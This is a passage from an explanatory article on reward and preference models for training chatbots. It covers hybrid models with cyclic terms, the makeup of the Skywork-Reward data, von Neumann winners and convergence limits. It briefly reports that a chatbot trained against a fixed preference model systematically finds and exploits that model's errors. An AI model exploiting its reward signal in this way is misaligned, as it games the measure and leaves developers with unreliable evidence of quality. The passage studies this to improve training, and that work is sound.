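| Round | Weight on score difference | Weight on cyclic term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

The first round doesn't use the cyclic term. With the Gemma-based models, the chatbot trained with the hybrid still beat the Bradley–Terry version after this round, by 40.3% to 37.4% on AlpacaEval and 36.7% to 32.9% on Arena-Hard. With the Llama-based models, it was ahead on AlpacaEval and slightly behind on Arena-Hard. The early gains therefore came from the hybrid's score or from doubling its weight, not from using cycles to choose between answers.

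Huang and colleagues also tried the reverse order, which starts with the cyclic term alone. With the Llama-based model, this gave 38.7% on AlpacaEval after three rounds, compared with 40.6% for constant weights and 41.9% for starting with the score. The model did best when the cyclic term had the least influence. They don't report a run that leaves the term out in every round, so these results don't show whether it helps.

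### Cycles or flexibility?

The hybrid is unlikely to have learned human cycles from its training pairs. They come from the second version of a collection described in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). In the first version, 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs (73%) came from Magpie, a dataset written by language models. An existing reward model had scored five answers to each Magpie prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the pair, so these labels follow a scalar score by construction.

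Of the remaining pairs, GPT-4 judged 8,504, and 6,709 follow a fixed rule that ranks refusals higher for harmful requests and answers higher for harmless ones. Only 7,221 pairs, about 9% of the dataset, rest on people's ratings of the answers, and those ratings can't show a cycle either.

A network could still learn a cycle by combining comparisons from different prompts. If raters prefer short answers to detailed ones on some prompts, detailed answers to cautious ones on others, and cautious answers to short ones on the rest, the network might predict a cycle for a new prompt where all three types appear. The training data would not show whether that prediction is right, since raters may want different things from different prompts.

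The gains more likely come from added flexibility. The vector term gives the network another way to use its features, and it may change the score the network learns during training. It can improve accuracy on new prompts without predicting any cycles, just as another layer might. On Arena votes, extra parameters for intransitive win rates hardly improved predictions, which is another reason to be cautious about attributing the gains to cycles.

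A direct test would require a dataset that can show cycles. Researchers could hold back the votes on some prompts and check whether the hybrid predicts which triangles are circular, and in which direction. As a control, they could compare the hybrid with a scalar model that has an equally flexible network.

### When no answer wins

If preferences form a cycle, the aim of training is no longer obvious, because every answer loses to some other one. One proposal is to treat training as a game in which two chatbots answer the same prompt and the one whose answer raters prefer wins. The target is a Nash equilibrium, where neither chatbot can gain by changing its strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each option a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues call such a mixture a von Neumann winner, and it has at least an even chance against any other strategy.

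For example, suppose A beats B with 80% of the votes, B beats C with 60% and C beats A with 60%. If every pair gets the same number of votes, HodgeRank and the Bradley–Terry model both rank A first, so a chatbot trained to maximise the score always answers A, even though raters prefer C to A 60% of the time. The equilibrium gives A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%, and no answer beats this mixture more than half the time.

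The two aims can lead to different answers even without a cycle. In the earlier example, A beat both other items, but HodgeRank put B first. The equilibrium there is always to answer A.

The main argument for this approach is that, if the preference probabilities are right, no other chatbot is preferred to the one it trains more than half the time on average, even if no scores fit the preferences. A chatbot that always chooses the same answer from a cycle doesn't have this guarantee.

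However, the guarantee depends on how accurate the preference model is. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, warn that a chatbot trained against a fixed model will systematically find and exploit the model's errors. This also happens with scalar reward models, but a model that can represent cycles has more to estimate. A cycle caused only by noise would still change the equilibrium.

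Mixing answers may also be a poor response to disagreement. If three equally large groups of raters produce the cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox, answering at random gives each person their favourite a third of the time. A chatbot that could identify each user's group could always give them their favourite.

The usual convergence proofs also don't describe what developers do. Huang and colleagues prove that the average of the chatbots from all rounds approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of rounds. In their experiments, they ran three rounds and evaluated each round's chatbot rather than the average. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the strategies from single rounds can keep circling the equilibrium even as their average approaches it. Training methods usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, which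 can steady the process but also shifts the equilibrium.

Formenti and colleagues instead use a game between two chatbots to find the preference model's errors. They train several preference models. One chatbot writes an answer, and the second sees it and writes an alternative meant to make the preference models disagree as much as possible. In small experiments with an artificial judge in place of human raters, this produced more comparisons that the preference models got wrong. Developers could send these pairs of answers to human raters, although the method misses any error that all the preference models share.
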